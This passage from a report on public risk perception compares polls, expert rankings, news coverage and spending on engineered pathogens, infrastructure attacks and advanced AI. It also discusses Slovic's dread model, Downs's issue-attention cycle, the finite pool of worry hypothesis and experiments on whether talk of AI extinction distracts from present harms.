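| Pollution of drinking water | 52.4% | 54.5% |
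| Biological warfare | 52.5% | 52.3% |
| AI replacing people in the workforce | No figure | 49.2% |
| Collapse of the electrical grid | No figure | 47.1% |
| New pandemic or major epidemic | 41.2% | 45.2% |
| Catching seasonal flu | 16.8% | 19.3% |

These fears only partly match the three threats. "Biological warfare" suggests an attack by a state, and might not bring to mind a small group with a homemade virus. The items on water and electricity cover failures from any cause, and the AI item is about jobs. Cyberterrorism comes closest to an attack on infrastructure, but people could also take it to mean stolen bank details. Neighbouring rows differ by only a few points, so the survey is poor evidence that Americans fear a failed grid more than a pandemic. About half of Americans say they fear each of the first six items. Corrupt government officials frightened more people than any of these,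 at 69.1%.

Cyberattacks also came first in a survey of 3,242 American adults that the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organisation, ran from September 7 to 18, 2023. El Baz and Park (2023), in *Americans More Concerned about Threats at Home Than Abroad*, report that 72% called cyberattacks on US computers a critical threat to the country's vital interests over the next ten years. Weakening democracy followed at 69%, and 52% called international terrorism a critical threat.

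A danger can disappear from the top of a list of public fears simply because the pollster stops asking about it. In Pew Research Center's *Americans see different global threats facing the country now* (2022), 71% of adults called cyberattacks from other countries a major threat, and 70% said the same of false information online. For Pew's *Americans' views of global threats differ by party, age* (2025), pollsters asked 3,605 adults in late March 2025 about only five threats: false information, terrorism, the global economy, climate change and infectious diseases. False information came first, again with about 70%, but the absence of cyberattacks from the list does not show that Americans had stopped worrying about them. Pew asked about infectious diseases both times, so the 7-point drop in the share who called them a major threat is more reliable evidence of a change in concern.

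Ratings also depend on how large a disaster people have in mind. *Topline questionnaire*, from an older survey of Americans by the AI governance research centre GovAI, defined a global risk as something that could have a significant negative impact on at least 10% of the world's population. The 2022 forecasting tournament used a similar threshold but counted deaths. A severe recession would meet GovAI's definition, so a high rating under it is weak evidence of how many people expect mass deaths.

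### Choosing the greatest danger

The Chicago Council also asked which of five dangers people found most threatening to humanity. Nuclear war came first with 37%, ahead of climate change (30%), a deadly pandemic (16%) and AI (14%), while very few people chose an asteroid. The options did not include cyberattacks, the danger that most Americans called critical for their country. Each figure has a margin of error of 2 points, so the results for a pandemic and AI are too close to rank.

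When people can choose only one danger, their opinion of one affects the scores of all the others. El Baz and Park found that 22% of Republicans but only 7% of Democrats chose AI, and that 50% of Republicans but 27% of Democrats chose nuclear war. But half of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 9% of Republicans. Among people who did not choose climate change, about 55% in both parties chose nuclear war, and the gap on AI narrowed to 24% of Republicans against 14% of Democrats. Disagreement about climate change could therefore explain the whole party difference on nuclear war and much of the difference on AI.

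The market research company Ipsos, which asks Americans each year which apocalypse worries them most, has seen the same effect when it changes the options. *Most Americans are worried about an apocalypse. But different ones* reports that two new options, the collapse of US democracy and of the US economy, took votes from climate change and World War III. About one person in ten still chose "none of these", so overall worry had probably changed little.

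In the 2026 survey, only 2% named killer robots as their chief worry. This is weak evidence that Americans dismiss advanced AI, because the phrase brings to mind a film. Someone who feared that AI would help terrorists make a virus or take over the economy might not choose "killer robots". Ipsos titled its write-up *World War III is Americans' new top apocalyptic worry*, but the text ranks total economic collapse first and World War III second. Both had risen by 5 points since the previous year. Shortly before the survey began, President Trump had threatened to end an entire civilisation, and a temporary ceasefire was announced while people were still answering.

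RAND's *U.S. Adults' Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* covers the same six dangers as its assessment for the US government, so it also has no separate entries for engineered pathogens or attacks on water and power.

### Naming dangers from memory

Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults what was most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Respondents wrote their answers in three blank spaces, because a list would have reminded them of dangers they might not have thought of. The researchers ran the survey online between July 31 and August 2, 2024, and weighted the answers to represent the population. They used an AI model to sort the answers into categories and checked the results by hand.

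They compared their results with a 2023 YouGov poll in which people in Britain picked up to three causes of extinction from a list. Nearly everyone in the first survey named three dangers, while people in the YouGov poll picked about two on average. To adjust roughly for this difference, the third column below shows two-thirds of each figure from the first survey.

| Cause of extinction | Named from memory, 2024 | Same, scaled to two answers | Picked from a list, 2023 |
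|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 39% | 38% |
| Nuclear weapons (2024 figure includes other weapons of mass destruction) | 42% | 28% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 17% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 6% | 17% |

After this adjustment, giving people a list makes little difference to the figures for climate change, pandemics or asteroids, but it nearly triples the figure for AI. It also doubles the figure for nuclear war, but that is because many people in the first survey just wrote "war", which Elsey and Moss counted separately. In that survey, 75% mentioned either war or weapons of mass destruction.

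Elsey and Moss suggest two reasons for the jump in AI's figure. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone mentions it, but then find the idea plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, in which case seeing it on an official list would reassure them. The first explanation would mean that few people worry about AI in daily life, and the second that polls based on memory miss real concern. A pollster could test this by asking people in private what they think others would say, but neither survey did so. The share of people who mention AI in answer to an open question seems fairly stable. An earlier study by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, asked the same question and found that 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people mentioned AI.

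People also rarely connected infrastructure with extinction. Elsey and Moss used some twenty categories, including aliens, divine judgement and overpopulation, but needed none for the failure of power or water systems. Water shortages shared a category with famine and drought. Pandemics that people blamed on experiments or bioterrorism had a separate category, so the 37% mainly reflects fear of disease in general.

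### What matters most to voters

Voters can think a catastrophe is likely without treating it as a top issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Of these, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The 25% in the title are the voters who thought extinction likely and did not name AI.

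So only about 2% of voters both thought AI would probably end humanity and named it as a top issue. About 7% of those who thought extinction likely named AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes both shares uncertain, but this belief seems to have made very little difference to whether someone treated AI as a priority. Most of the 6% who named AI apparently had another concern in mind, perhaps jobs.

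Political scientists call this salience, meaning how readily an issue comes to mind as important. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at the magazine The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Consistent with this, voters in the same poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, which already have the most contact with AI.

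Voters may also have other reasons for not naming AI as a top issue. Some may say "likely" to a pollster about something they have never considered and don't really believe. Others may believe it but expect it to happen long after the next election, or think that no politician could prevent it. The question about top issues also limits each voter to two answers, and the cost of living is usually one of them. So even if few voters name AI, that doesn't show they would oppose action on it.

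### AXA's experts and the public

Few surveys put one list of risks to both experts and the public. The insurer AXA has done so with Ipsos for 13 years. Its *Future Risks Report* (2026) draws on 4,345 experts in 62 countries and regions and 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries. According to L'ADN's *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années ?* (2026), each person chose five of 20 risks and ranked them by their potential impact over the next five to ten years. In AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2025), a first choice earned five points, a second choice four, and so on down to one, so a risk that everyone considered the sixth most serious would have scored nothing.

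In 2026 the experts ranked "AI and big data" as the top risk for the first time. It also rose from seventh to second among the public, behind climate change. The table shows how the experts' ranking changed and how the public ranked the same risks in 2025. The public's 2025 ranking comes from Atlas Magazine (2025), and the experts' full top ten for 2026 comes from the Korean article *기후변화보다 AI가 더 위험"…AXA, 세계 10대 미래 위험 발표* (이, 2026).

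| Risk | Experts, 2025 | Experts, 2026 | Public, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and big data | 4th | 1st | 7th |
| Cybersecurity | 3rd | 4th | 3rd |
| Energy | 8th | 5th | Outside the top ten |
| Pandemics and infectious diseases | Outside the top ten | Outside the top ten | 5th |

The clearest disagreement is about disease. Experts ranked pandemics first in 2020, but pandemics had left their top ten by 2025, when the public still ranked them fifth. The public also ranked new security threats and terrorism second that year, while the experts left them out of their top ten. Engineered pathogens are not listed separately but could fall under either category, which suggests that the public may worry about them more than AXA's experts do.

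Infrastructure is spread over several entries. Risk & Insurance's *The Fragmentation Factor* reports that cyber warfare against critical infrastructure was the leading cyber concern in 2025, cited by 39% of experts. The energy entry covers supply and prices as well as attacks, and its rise in 2026 was probably due in part to a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil tankers.

AI's first place in AXA's ranking has little to do with catastrophe. Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026) reports that 34% of experts and 34% of the public were most concerned about human rights, bias and the misuse of data. Jobs came next, at 28% of experts and 30% of the public, followed by the difficulty of explaining an AI system's decisions.

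The "experts" know a great deal about insurance, but most are not specialists in AI or virology. L'ADN reports that 89% of them work for AXA and that the rest come from its professional networks. In 2025, when AXA employees made up 82% of the panel, AXA explained that it had included all staff, not only those with expertise in specific areas. One AXA executive told L'ADN that large companies keep asking who is responsible when an algorithm causes damage, which an insurer has good reason to worry about regardless of its views on extinction.

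Changes to the survey may have helped AI reach first place. AXA altered the panel and cut the list from 25 risks to 20. The 2025 list had separate entries for ethical risks from technology and for smart and autonomous systems. If AXA merged either into the AI entry, AI could have gained points without anyone becoming more worried about it. But the new list alone probably can't explain a rise of five places among the public, which also continues an earlier trend. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, AI rose from 14th to 4th among experts but only from 19th to 11th among the public, according to AXA (2023).

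Global averages hide large differences between countries. In Morocco, the public ranked pandemics first and AI fourth, while the 129 experts ranked cyber risks first and AI second, according to iAfrica's *Moroccan Experts Rank Cyber Risk Ahead of AI*. In Spain, the public ranked AI eighth, yet El Español's *Los riesgos ligados a la IA y el cambio climático* (2026) reports that 75% of Spaniards feel vulnerable to it, compared with 67% of people worldwide. AXA seems to have asked at least some of its vulnerability questions only of people who had chosen the risk in question. If it did so here, the 75% covers only the minority of Spaniards who chose AI.

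Recent events can also change the ranking, but they don't always. Pandemics rose from 8th to 1st in one year, according to AXA (2020). The 2026 survey ran from May 14 to June 24, amid fears about Ebola and hantavirus, yet pandemics did not return to the experts' top ten. The survey ended before the attack on Hugging Face in July and the attacks on American water systems later that month, so it did not measure any effect they had on opinion.

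### Voters and AI specialists

Comparisons of the public with people who work on AI are less consistent than AXA's survey of insurers. In a 2024 comparison, US voters rated the misuse of AI as more damaging than AI experts did. But on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the public thought a moderately large AI disaster by 2050 was little more than half as likely as the experts did.

The public seems to give higher probabilities than experts for extinction but lower ones for a smaller disaster. In an earlier US survey that Elsey and Moss cite, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, five times the figure from AI experts in the 2022 tournament. Many people probably use 10% or 20% to mean "it could happen", and the most common single answer was about 1%, so the median doesn't necessarily mean that the public considers extinction almost as likely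 as an accident that kills 50 people.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic gave the best-known explanation for such gaps in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had people rate dozens of hazards on characteristics such as how new they are and whether people choose to run the risk. Statistical analysis showed that most of these characteristics fell into two groups:

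- **Dread.** A hazard scores high if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, and if the people in danger did not choose it or do not benefit from it.
- **Unfamiliarity.** A hazard scores high if it is new, invisible or poorly understood by science, or if its harm appears only after a delay.

The more dread a hazard aroused, the more people wanted the government to reduce it. Experts' ratings followed average annual deaths much more closely. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, university students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the most dangerous, while experts ranked it 20th.

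Slovic's account best explains fears about disease. An engineered pathogen is invisible, new and impossible to recall once released, and its victims did not choose to face it. Seasonal flu is also invisible, but it is familiar because people catch it every winter. The account therefore predicts that people will fear biological warfare most, then a new pandemic, then flu, and the Chapman survey found that order.

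Ebola, a deadly disease that was new to the United States, is a more extreme case. RAND's *How the Public Perceives Ebola Risk in the United States* (2015) reports a survey from late October 2014, during an epidemic in West Africa. About one American in six put their own chance of catching the disease above 10%, when the true chance in the United States was almost zero. Some of that overestimate may come from the way people use percentages, but it is hard to imagine as many people giving that answer for a disease they feared less.

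Americans in the Chapman survey feared the collapse of the grid about as much as a new pandemic, although power cuts should cause much less fear. People have lived through them, can see what has gone wrong and expect the lights to come back on. In Ipsos' *WTF War Topline* (2023), 65% of Americans felt at least somewhat prepared for a power cut, compared with 34% for the coming effects of climate change. The Chapman respondents may see a collapse as quite different from an ordinary power cut, since no blackout has ever covered the whole United States. If so, a pollster who asked about "a long power cut" might get a much lower figure for almost the same event.

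Cyberattacks fit the account less well, because they lead several of the American lists even though computer crime has become ordinary. In a 2026 Ipsos poll, half of Americans said they had been the victim of a scam or identity theft in the past year. Such experience may have made larger attacks easier to imagine.

AI fits Slovic's account least well. Under that account, the public should fear AI more than experts do because it is new, hard to understand and possibly uncontrollable. The 2024 comparison of voters and AI experts matches this prediction, but AXA's rankings do not. The public ranked AI lower than AXA's experts did in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and AI rose in the public's ranking as more people used it. Unfamiliarity also doesn't seem frightening in itself. In the Chapman survey, 25.9% of Americans said they were afraid of technology they don't understand, compared with 35.2% who were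 afraid of sharks.

A defender of Slovic could reasonably reply that AXA's experts are mostly insurance staff, not the kind of specialists he studied. Experts also can't base their ratings of AI catastrophes or engineered pandemics on yearly death counts, as they could for nuclear power, because no such counts exist. Their estimates may depend on dread and novelty as much as anyone else's do.

The account is also too easy to fit to the results afterwards. In the Chapman survey, slightly more people feared polluted drinking water than biological warfare. One could explain this by pointing out that contamination is invisible and drinking water is unavoidable, but if biological warfare had ranked higher, one could have pointed out that it is newer and deadlier. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to measure how dreaded and how unfamiliar each danger seems before asking how much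 people fear it. None of the polls described here did this for all three threats.

### Values and the limits of information

Differences between voters are also hard to explain by the dangers themselves, since traits such as a virus's invisibility are the same for everyone. Pew Research Center found that Democrats were 26 percentage points more likely than Republicans to call infectious diseases a major threat, while Republicans were 16 points more likely to say the same of terrorism.

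Friedman (2014) asked 3,000 Americans to compare pairs of life-threatening risks, drawn from a list of 100, on nine dimensions. He concluded that people's priorities depend more on which victims they think deserve protection, and which areas of life they think the government should enter, than on misjudgments of how large each risk is. Someone might know that heart disease kills far more people than terrorism and still want the government to put terrorism first, because they believe its victims did nothing to bring it on themselves.

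Slovic would have agreed with part of this, since he argued that ordinary people care about fairness and consent as well as the number of deaths, and that experts shouldn't dismiss those concerns as mistakes. The two views differ more on what would change people's minds. Accurate figures should help if people mainly misjudge the size of a risk, but will help much less if people disagree about what the government owes to whom.

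Friedman's respondents judged dangers with known death tolls, so his finding may not apply to engineered pandemics or advanced AI. But The Argument's poll gives some reason to think it might. Voters who expected AI to end humanity were not far more likely than other voters to name it as a top issue, although they should have been if people's priorities depended largely on how big they believed a danger was.

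## How news coverage, attention and money are divided

Opinion polls record what people say about a danger when asked. To measure how much attention it gets otherwise, researchers count news stories, web searches and shared links, and they can also track new laws, grants and public spending. People have less reason to try to look respectable when they search the web than when they talk to a pollster. But each of these measures covers something narrower than concern, and hardly anyone has applied them to engineered pathogens, attacks on infrastructure and advanced AI together.

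### What the counts leave out

A count of news stories depends on the search words. A search for "virus" returns stories about malicious software as well as disease, and a search for "infrastructure" may miss a report on a hacked water plant. A story about a chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen belongs under both AI and biology. The count also doesn't measure how many people read the stories.

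Web searches are closer to what readers want to know, but people look up things that interest them as well as things that frighten them. University of Colorado Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) reports that searches for "climate change" soared within days of Greta Thunberg's speech to the United Nations in September 2019. By summer 2020, searches about the environment had fallen to new lows, although the danger from climate change was much the same. Google's public tool also shows searches relative to the busiest moment, which scores 100, so a steep rise on the chart may represent only a few people.

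The number of new laws is a poor measure of attention to catastrophic risk. Stanford University's AI Index counted 131 AI-related laws that US states passed in 2024, up from 49 in 2023. Many dealt with faked images and similar harms, and the total gives a minor amendment the same weight as a law that creates a regulator. Comparing the number of new laws on AI and infrastructure would also be misleading, because power and water companies have had regulators for decades and may need fewer new laws.

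### News about AI risks

No published study seems to count news stories about all three threats using the same method. The best recent work is only about AI, so it can show which AI risks get coverage, but not whether AI gets more than disease or attacks on the grid.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorts the AI risks in news stories from 27 countries, none of them in Latin America, into six types. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, cognitive risks, unsafe content, existential risks and environmental risks. Existential risks made up a small but not negligible share of the coverage, so a rise in stories about AI risk is poor evidence of a rise in stories about AI catastrophe.

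*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) puts socioeconomic and environmental risks in a single category, which was among the most prominent. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, which lists environmental risks separately, reports almost no coverage of them. Both results could be right if most stories in the joint category were about jobs and inequality, but a reader who saw only that category might think newspapers often wrote about AI's environmental effects. The way risks are grouped affects their ranking in news coverage, as it does in an expert survey.

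Right-leaning US outlets reported most on malicious actors and the misuse of AI, while left-leaning outlets reported most on socioeconomic and environmental risks. A story about someone using AI to help engineer a pathogen or attack a power company would presumably count as misuse, so conservative readers may see AI linked to the other two threats more often.

The tone of AI coverage changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used software to label the kind of situation each passage described, such as someone giving a warning. The share of warnings rose to as much as three times its earlier level, and the share of passages about risky situations rose to 1.87 times. But only about 48% of the passages about risky situations explicitly mentioned AI as part of the situation. Journalists also wrote more often about "AI risks"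 or "AI dangers" without saying which ones they meant, so counting these phrases can't separate fears of unemployment from fears of extinction.

### Public budgets and grants

Spending is better evidence of a government's commitment than news coverage is, because the government has to give something up to pay for it. Neither the US nor the UK government seems to publish a budget that separates the three threats, so the table shows some of the nearest official figures. The US figures are sums Congress approved for the 2024 fiscal year. The UK figures come from the government's 2023 Biological Security Strategy, its 2022 National Cyber Strategy and AISI's description of its own budget.

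| Spending | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| US medical countermeasures and national stockpile | $2.82 billion in 2024 | Vaccines, drugs and supplies for natural outbreaks and attacks, including chemical and nuclear ones; leaves out most basic research and military programmes |
| US Department of Energy's cybersecurity office | $200 million in 2024 | Electricity, oil and gas, and some emergency response; leaves out water |
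| US AI Safety Institute | Up to $10 million in 2024 | Tests and standards for advanced AI; leaves out research that other agencies fund |
| UK biological security | About £1.5 billion a year | Natural, accidental and deliberate threats to people, animals and plants |
| UK cybersecurity and old government computers | £2.6 billion over three years | The whole country's cybersecurity, with no separate figure for water or power |
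| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | Tests of advanced models and research on making AI safer |

The 282-to-1 spending ratio in the table does not measure how much more the United States cared about biology than about AI. The biology funding buys medicines, which are expensive and expire, and much of it would be worth spending even if nobody had ever engineered a pathogen. Testing AI models requires computers and skilled staff, but no warehouses for storing supplies.

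The biggest omission is private spending. Power companies and water utilities pay for much of their own security and pass the cost on to customers. AI companies do a great deal of their own safety research but have no common definition of it, so one company may include work that another would call ordinary product development. Judging how neglected each threat is would require figures for both private and public spending.

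Large philanthropic gifts are also hard to compare. In January 2022 the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust pledged $300 million to CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, pledged $100 million for US cybersecurity in 2024, about half of it to protect infrastructure such as power grids. Coefficient Giving said in February 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on one round of grants for technical AI safety research. That October the OpenAI Foundation said it would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but not how it would divide the money between them.

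The OpenAI Foundation has committed more than 600 times as much as Coefficient Giving plans to give in its grant round, but over an unspecified number of years rather than a few months. To compare donors fairly, a researcher would have to add up what each paid out in the same year and decide how much of a vaccine grant counts as protection against engineered pathogens.

### The issue-attention cycle

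In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which public interest in a problem tends to rise and fall. At first only specialists worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people call for a quick solution. Their interest fades as they learn how much a solution would cost, or as they become bored or discouraged, until another issue takes its place. The problem may still be as serious as it was at the start, though the agencies and programmes that politicians set up during the alarm often survive.

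Polls on infectious disease follow much of this pattern. The table shows the share of Americans who called the spread of infectious diseases a major threat to the country. The figures up to 2020 come from *Americans See Spread of Disease as Top International Threat* (Poushter and Fagan, 2020), and the later ones come from two other Pew articles.

| Survey | Major threat | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
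| 2014 | 52% | Ebola epidemic in West Africa |
| March 3–12, 2020 | 73% | Covid-19 spreading in the United States |
| March 13–29, 2020 | 84% | After President Trump declared a national emergency |
| March 2022 | 57% | Third year of the pandemic |
| March 2025 | About 50% | Emergency over |

The figure for the whole of March 2020 was 79%, from a telephone survey of 1,000 adults. In its 2022 article, Pew Research Center gives 76% for that month, probably because it compares its online panel with an earlier online survey. By either measure, concern fell by about 20 points in two years.

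Concern about Covid-19 itself fell much faster. In June 2020, 58% of Americans called the coronavirus outbreak a very big problem for the country, but by spring 2022, 19% did. The two questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people stopped seeing Covid-19 as an urgent problem while still seeing infectious disease as a serious threat.

Poushter and Fagan found that Democrats and Republicans were equally concerned about infectious disease in March 2020. Two years later, 70% of Democrats but only 41% of Republicans called it a major threat, so Republicans accounted for most of the decline. Boredom alone can't explain this, because it should have affected both parties about equally. A political argument over Covid-19 seems a more likely cause. By 2025, Pew Research Center found less concern in both parties and a slightly smaller gap of 26 points.

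Concern also fell in other rich countries. In Germany it dropped from 55% in 2020 to 49% in 2022 and 28% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Spread of infectious diseases as a threat* (2025). But a median of 85% across nine middle-income countries still called infectious disease a major threat in 2025, compared with 53% across 16 high-income countries. A fall in attention in Europe or North America is a poor guide to what people think elsewhere.

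Downs expected a problem to keep somewhat more attention after the cycle than it had before. The American figure for 2025 was about the same as the one for 2014, which seems to contradict him. However, Pew asked the 2014 question during the Ebola epidemic, which may have raised concern, and worded it slightly differently. The UK's Health Security Agency is a clearer example of what remains after the cycle. The government set it up in 2021, during the pandemic, and it still exists although the alarm has subsided.

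The AI incidents of 2026 are harder to fit into the cycle. The attack on Hugging Face in July was the kind of event Downs had in mind, a dramatic confirmation of something specialists had warned about. But OpenAI promised new safety rules in August and rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in September, and its models had solved AISI's hardest test by December. Each event gave editors a new story before interest in the last one had faded, so a decline in attention is harder to see than it would be after a single disaster with no further news.

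Hackers also attacked American water systems within two weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. A rise in public worry about cyberattacks that summer could have come from either event, and a count of news stories about "cyberattacks" would include both. The Argument and AXA both finished their 2026 surveys before either attack. If they ask the same questions in 2027, they can compare the answers with those from before the attacks, but a change over a whole year could have many other causes.

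### A finite pool of worry

When one danger dominates the news, public support for addressing others might fall. According to the finite pool of worry hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so they worry less about other threats when they worry more about one. If this is true, a campaign about AI could weaken support for protection against pandemics, and a large blackout could weaken support for protection against both.

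Researchers originally used the idea to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work by Lorraine Whitmarsh and Elke Weber, who found that people took climate change less seriously after the 2008 recession. Covid-19 was a much stronger test because it suddenly gave nearly everyone something new to worry about. Whitmarsh and Weber each worked on one of the main studies of its effects, and neither study found much support for the idea.

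Evensen and colleagues questioned the same 1,858 people in the UK in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after about three months of lockdown. Three of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was did not change significantly. The fourth measured how serious respondents thought it was for themselves and their families, and its average fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. When respondents were asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid-19.

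People nevertheless talked about climate change much less. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of tweets from the UK in the year before March 2020 and in 0.064% over the following months. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, found an even larger drop on Facebook in the United States, where links about climate change fell from 0.25% to 0.05% of all links shared in a day. The number of climate links also fell, so their share did not shrink only because people posted more about Covid-19. Sharing recovered for a while in autumn 2020, during record wildfires, and rose most in the western states, where many of the fires were.

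Spisak and colleagues prefer data on article sharing to surveys because people may tell pollsters they care about climate change but do little about it. That criticism is fair, but people can only share published articles, so part of the drop in sharing may reflect editors' decisions rather than a loss of interest among readers.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured both attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people became more worried about Covid-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The researchers concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

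The project's conference poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), draws on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As Covid-19 cases rose, people paid less attention to terrorism but worried about it slightly more, the same pattern as for climate change. Attention to unemployment and the economy instead increased along with attention to Covid-19, presumably because lockdowns had put people out of work.

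If that pattern holds for other dangers, the three threats may compete for attention less than their separate rankings suggest. News of an AI-assisted attack on a water company would probably draw attention to both AI and infrastructure. An ordinary flu pandemic would be more likely to push both out of the news.

In April 2020, Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues randomly assigned 3,203 Americans to a survey about either the coronavirus or climate change (*Credible Threat*, 2020). Some respondents then saw a list of three kinds of pandemic research and three kinds of climate research, and ticked the ones they wanted the government to fund. Those surveyed about the coronavirus chose an average of 1.72 pandemic items and 0.61 climate items. Those surveyed about climate change chose 1.45 and 1.00.

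So people gave more support to action on the threat they had just been thinking about. Bostrom and colleagues see this as partial support for the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry. But everyone answered questions about one of the two threats first, so the experiment can't show whether thinking about the coronavirus reduced support for climate research or thinking about climate change increased it. A third group that hadn't first answered questions about either threat would have helped separate these effects.

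People who supported one kind of research also tended to support the other. The correlation was 0.41 after allowing for political views, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some voters seem to want governments to deal with large shared dangers, whichever one is in the news.

*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, calls the evidence on the hypothesis mixed and cites studies in which worry about climate change fell during the pandemic or armed conflicts. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a permanent worry for many people in the UK. Worry about engineered pathogens or loss of control of AI might be easier to displace, because few people have had decades to form a settled opinion about those threats.

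Pew's polls on disease and cyberattacks provide a rough check on whether people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among threats. In March 2020, when concern about disease was at a record high, 72% of Americans also called cyberattacks from other countries a major threat. Two years later, concern about disease had fallen by about 20 points. Concern about cyberattacks had also fallen slightly, though it could have risen if worry had shifted from disease. Concern about Russia, China and the global economy did rise, but the war in Ukraine and high inflation are simpler explanations for much of that increase.

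Money and official time are limited, even if worry is not. A parliamentary committee that spends a month on AI can't spend the same month on laboratory safety. Bostrom and colleagues wrote in 2020 that governments had begun to cut spending on other global risks, including climate change, because of the pandemic's economic effects, but their experiment did not test that claim. A study of worry can't show how governments divide their budgets, because a minister might cut a programme when tax revenue falls, even though voters are as worried as before.

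### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

A similar argument divides people who work on AI. Critics of the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* said that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with a total of 10,800 people. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 in the United States, except for part of the second, which ran in the UK.

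Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

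As expected, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

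One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses before the three experiments, and with so many tests some large differences will appear by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The effect disappeared in the third experiment, for which they recruited 4,800 new people.

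This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people care less about bias or job losses, but weaker evidence about the effect of months of coverage. Participants could also give every harm a high score, so the result might have been different if they had been asked to divide a fixed sum of money between the two kinds of harm.

The critics were mostly worried about governments, companies and funders rather than individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, counts Hoes and Gilardi's results against the simple idea that individuals get distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. A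 blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, uses the experiments to reject the distraction argument altogether. That goes too far, since officials with one budget may have to choose between two problems that voters find equally worrying.

Longer exposure to the argument that AI could cause human extinction can change some people's minds. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him in a longer conversation, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event.

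The audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the midpoint of one to the midpoint of the next. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and about 61% of the audience didn't change their answer. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

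The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards, 96% agreed. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with him. Nobody questioned the audience again a month later, so it is unclear whether the new estimates lasted.

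The priority question used the wording of the *Statement on AI Risk*, which also mentions pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares did not ask about the other risks separately, so stronger agreement after the talk could mean that someone worried more about AI, less about pandemics, or more about both.

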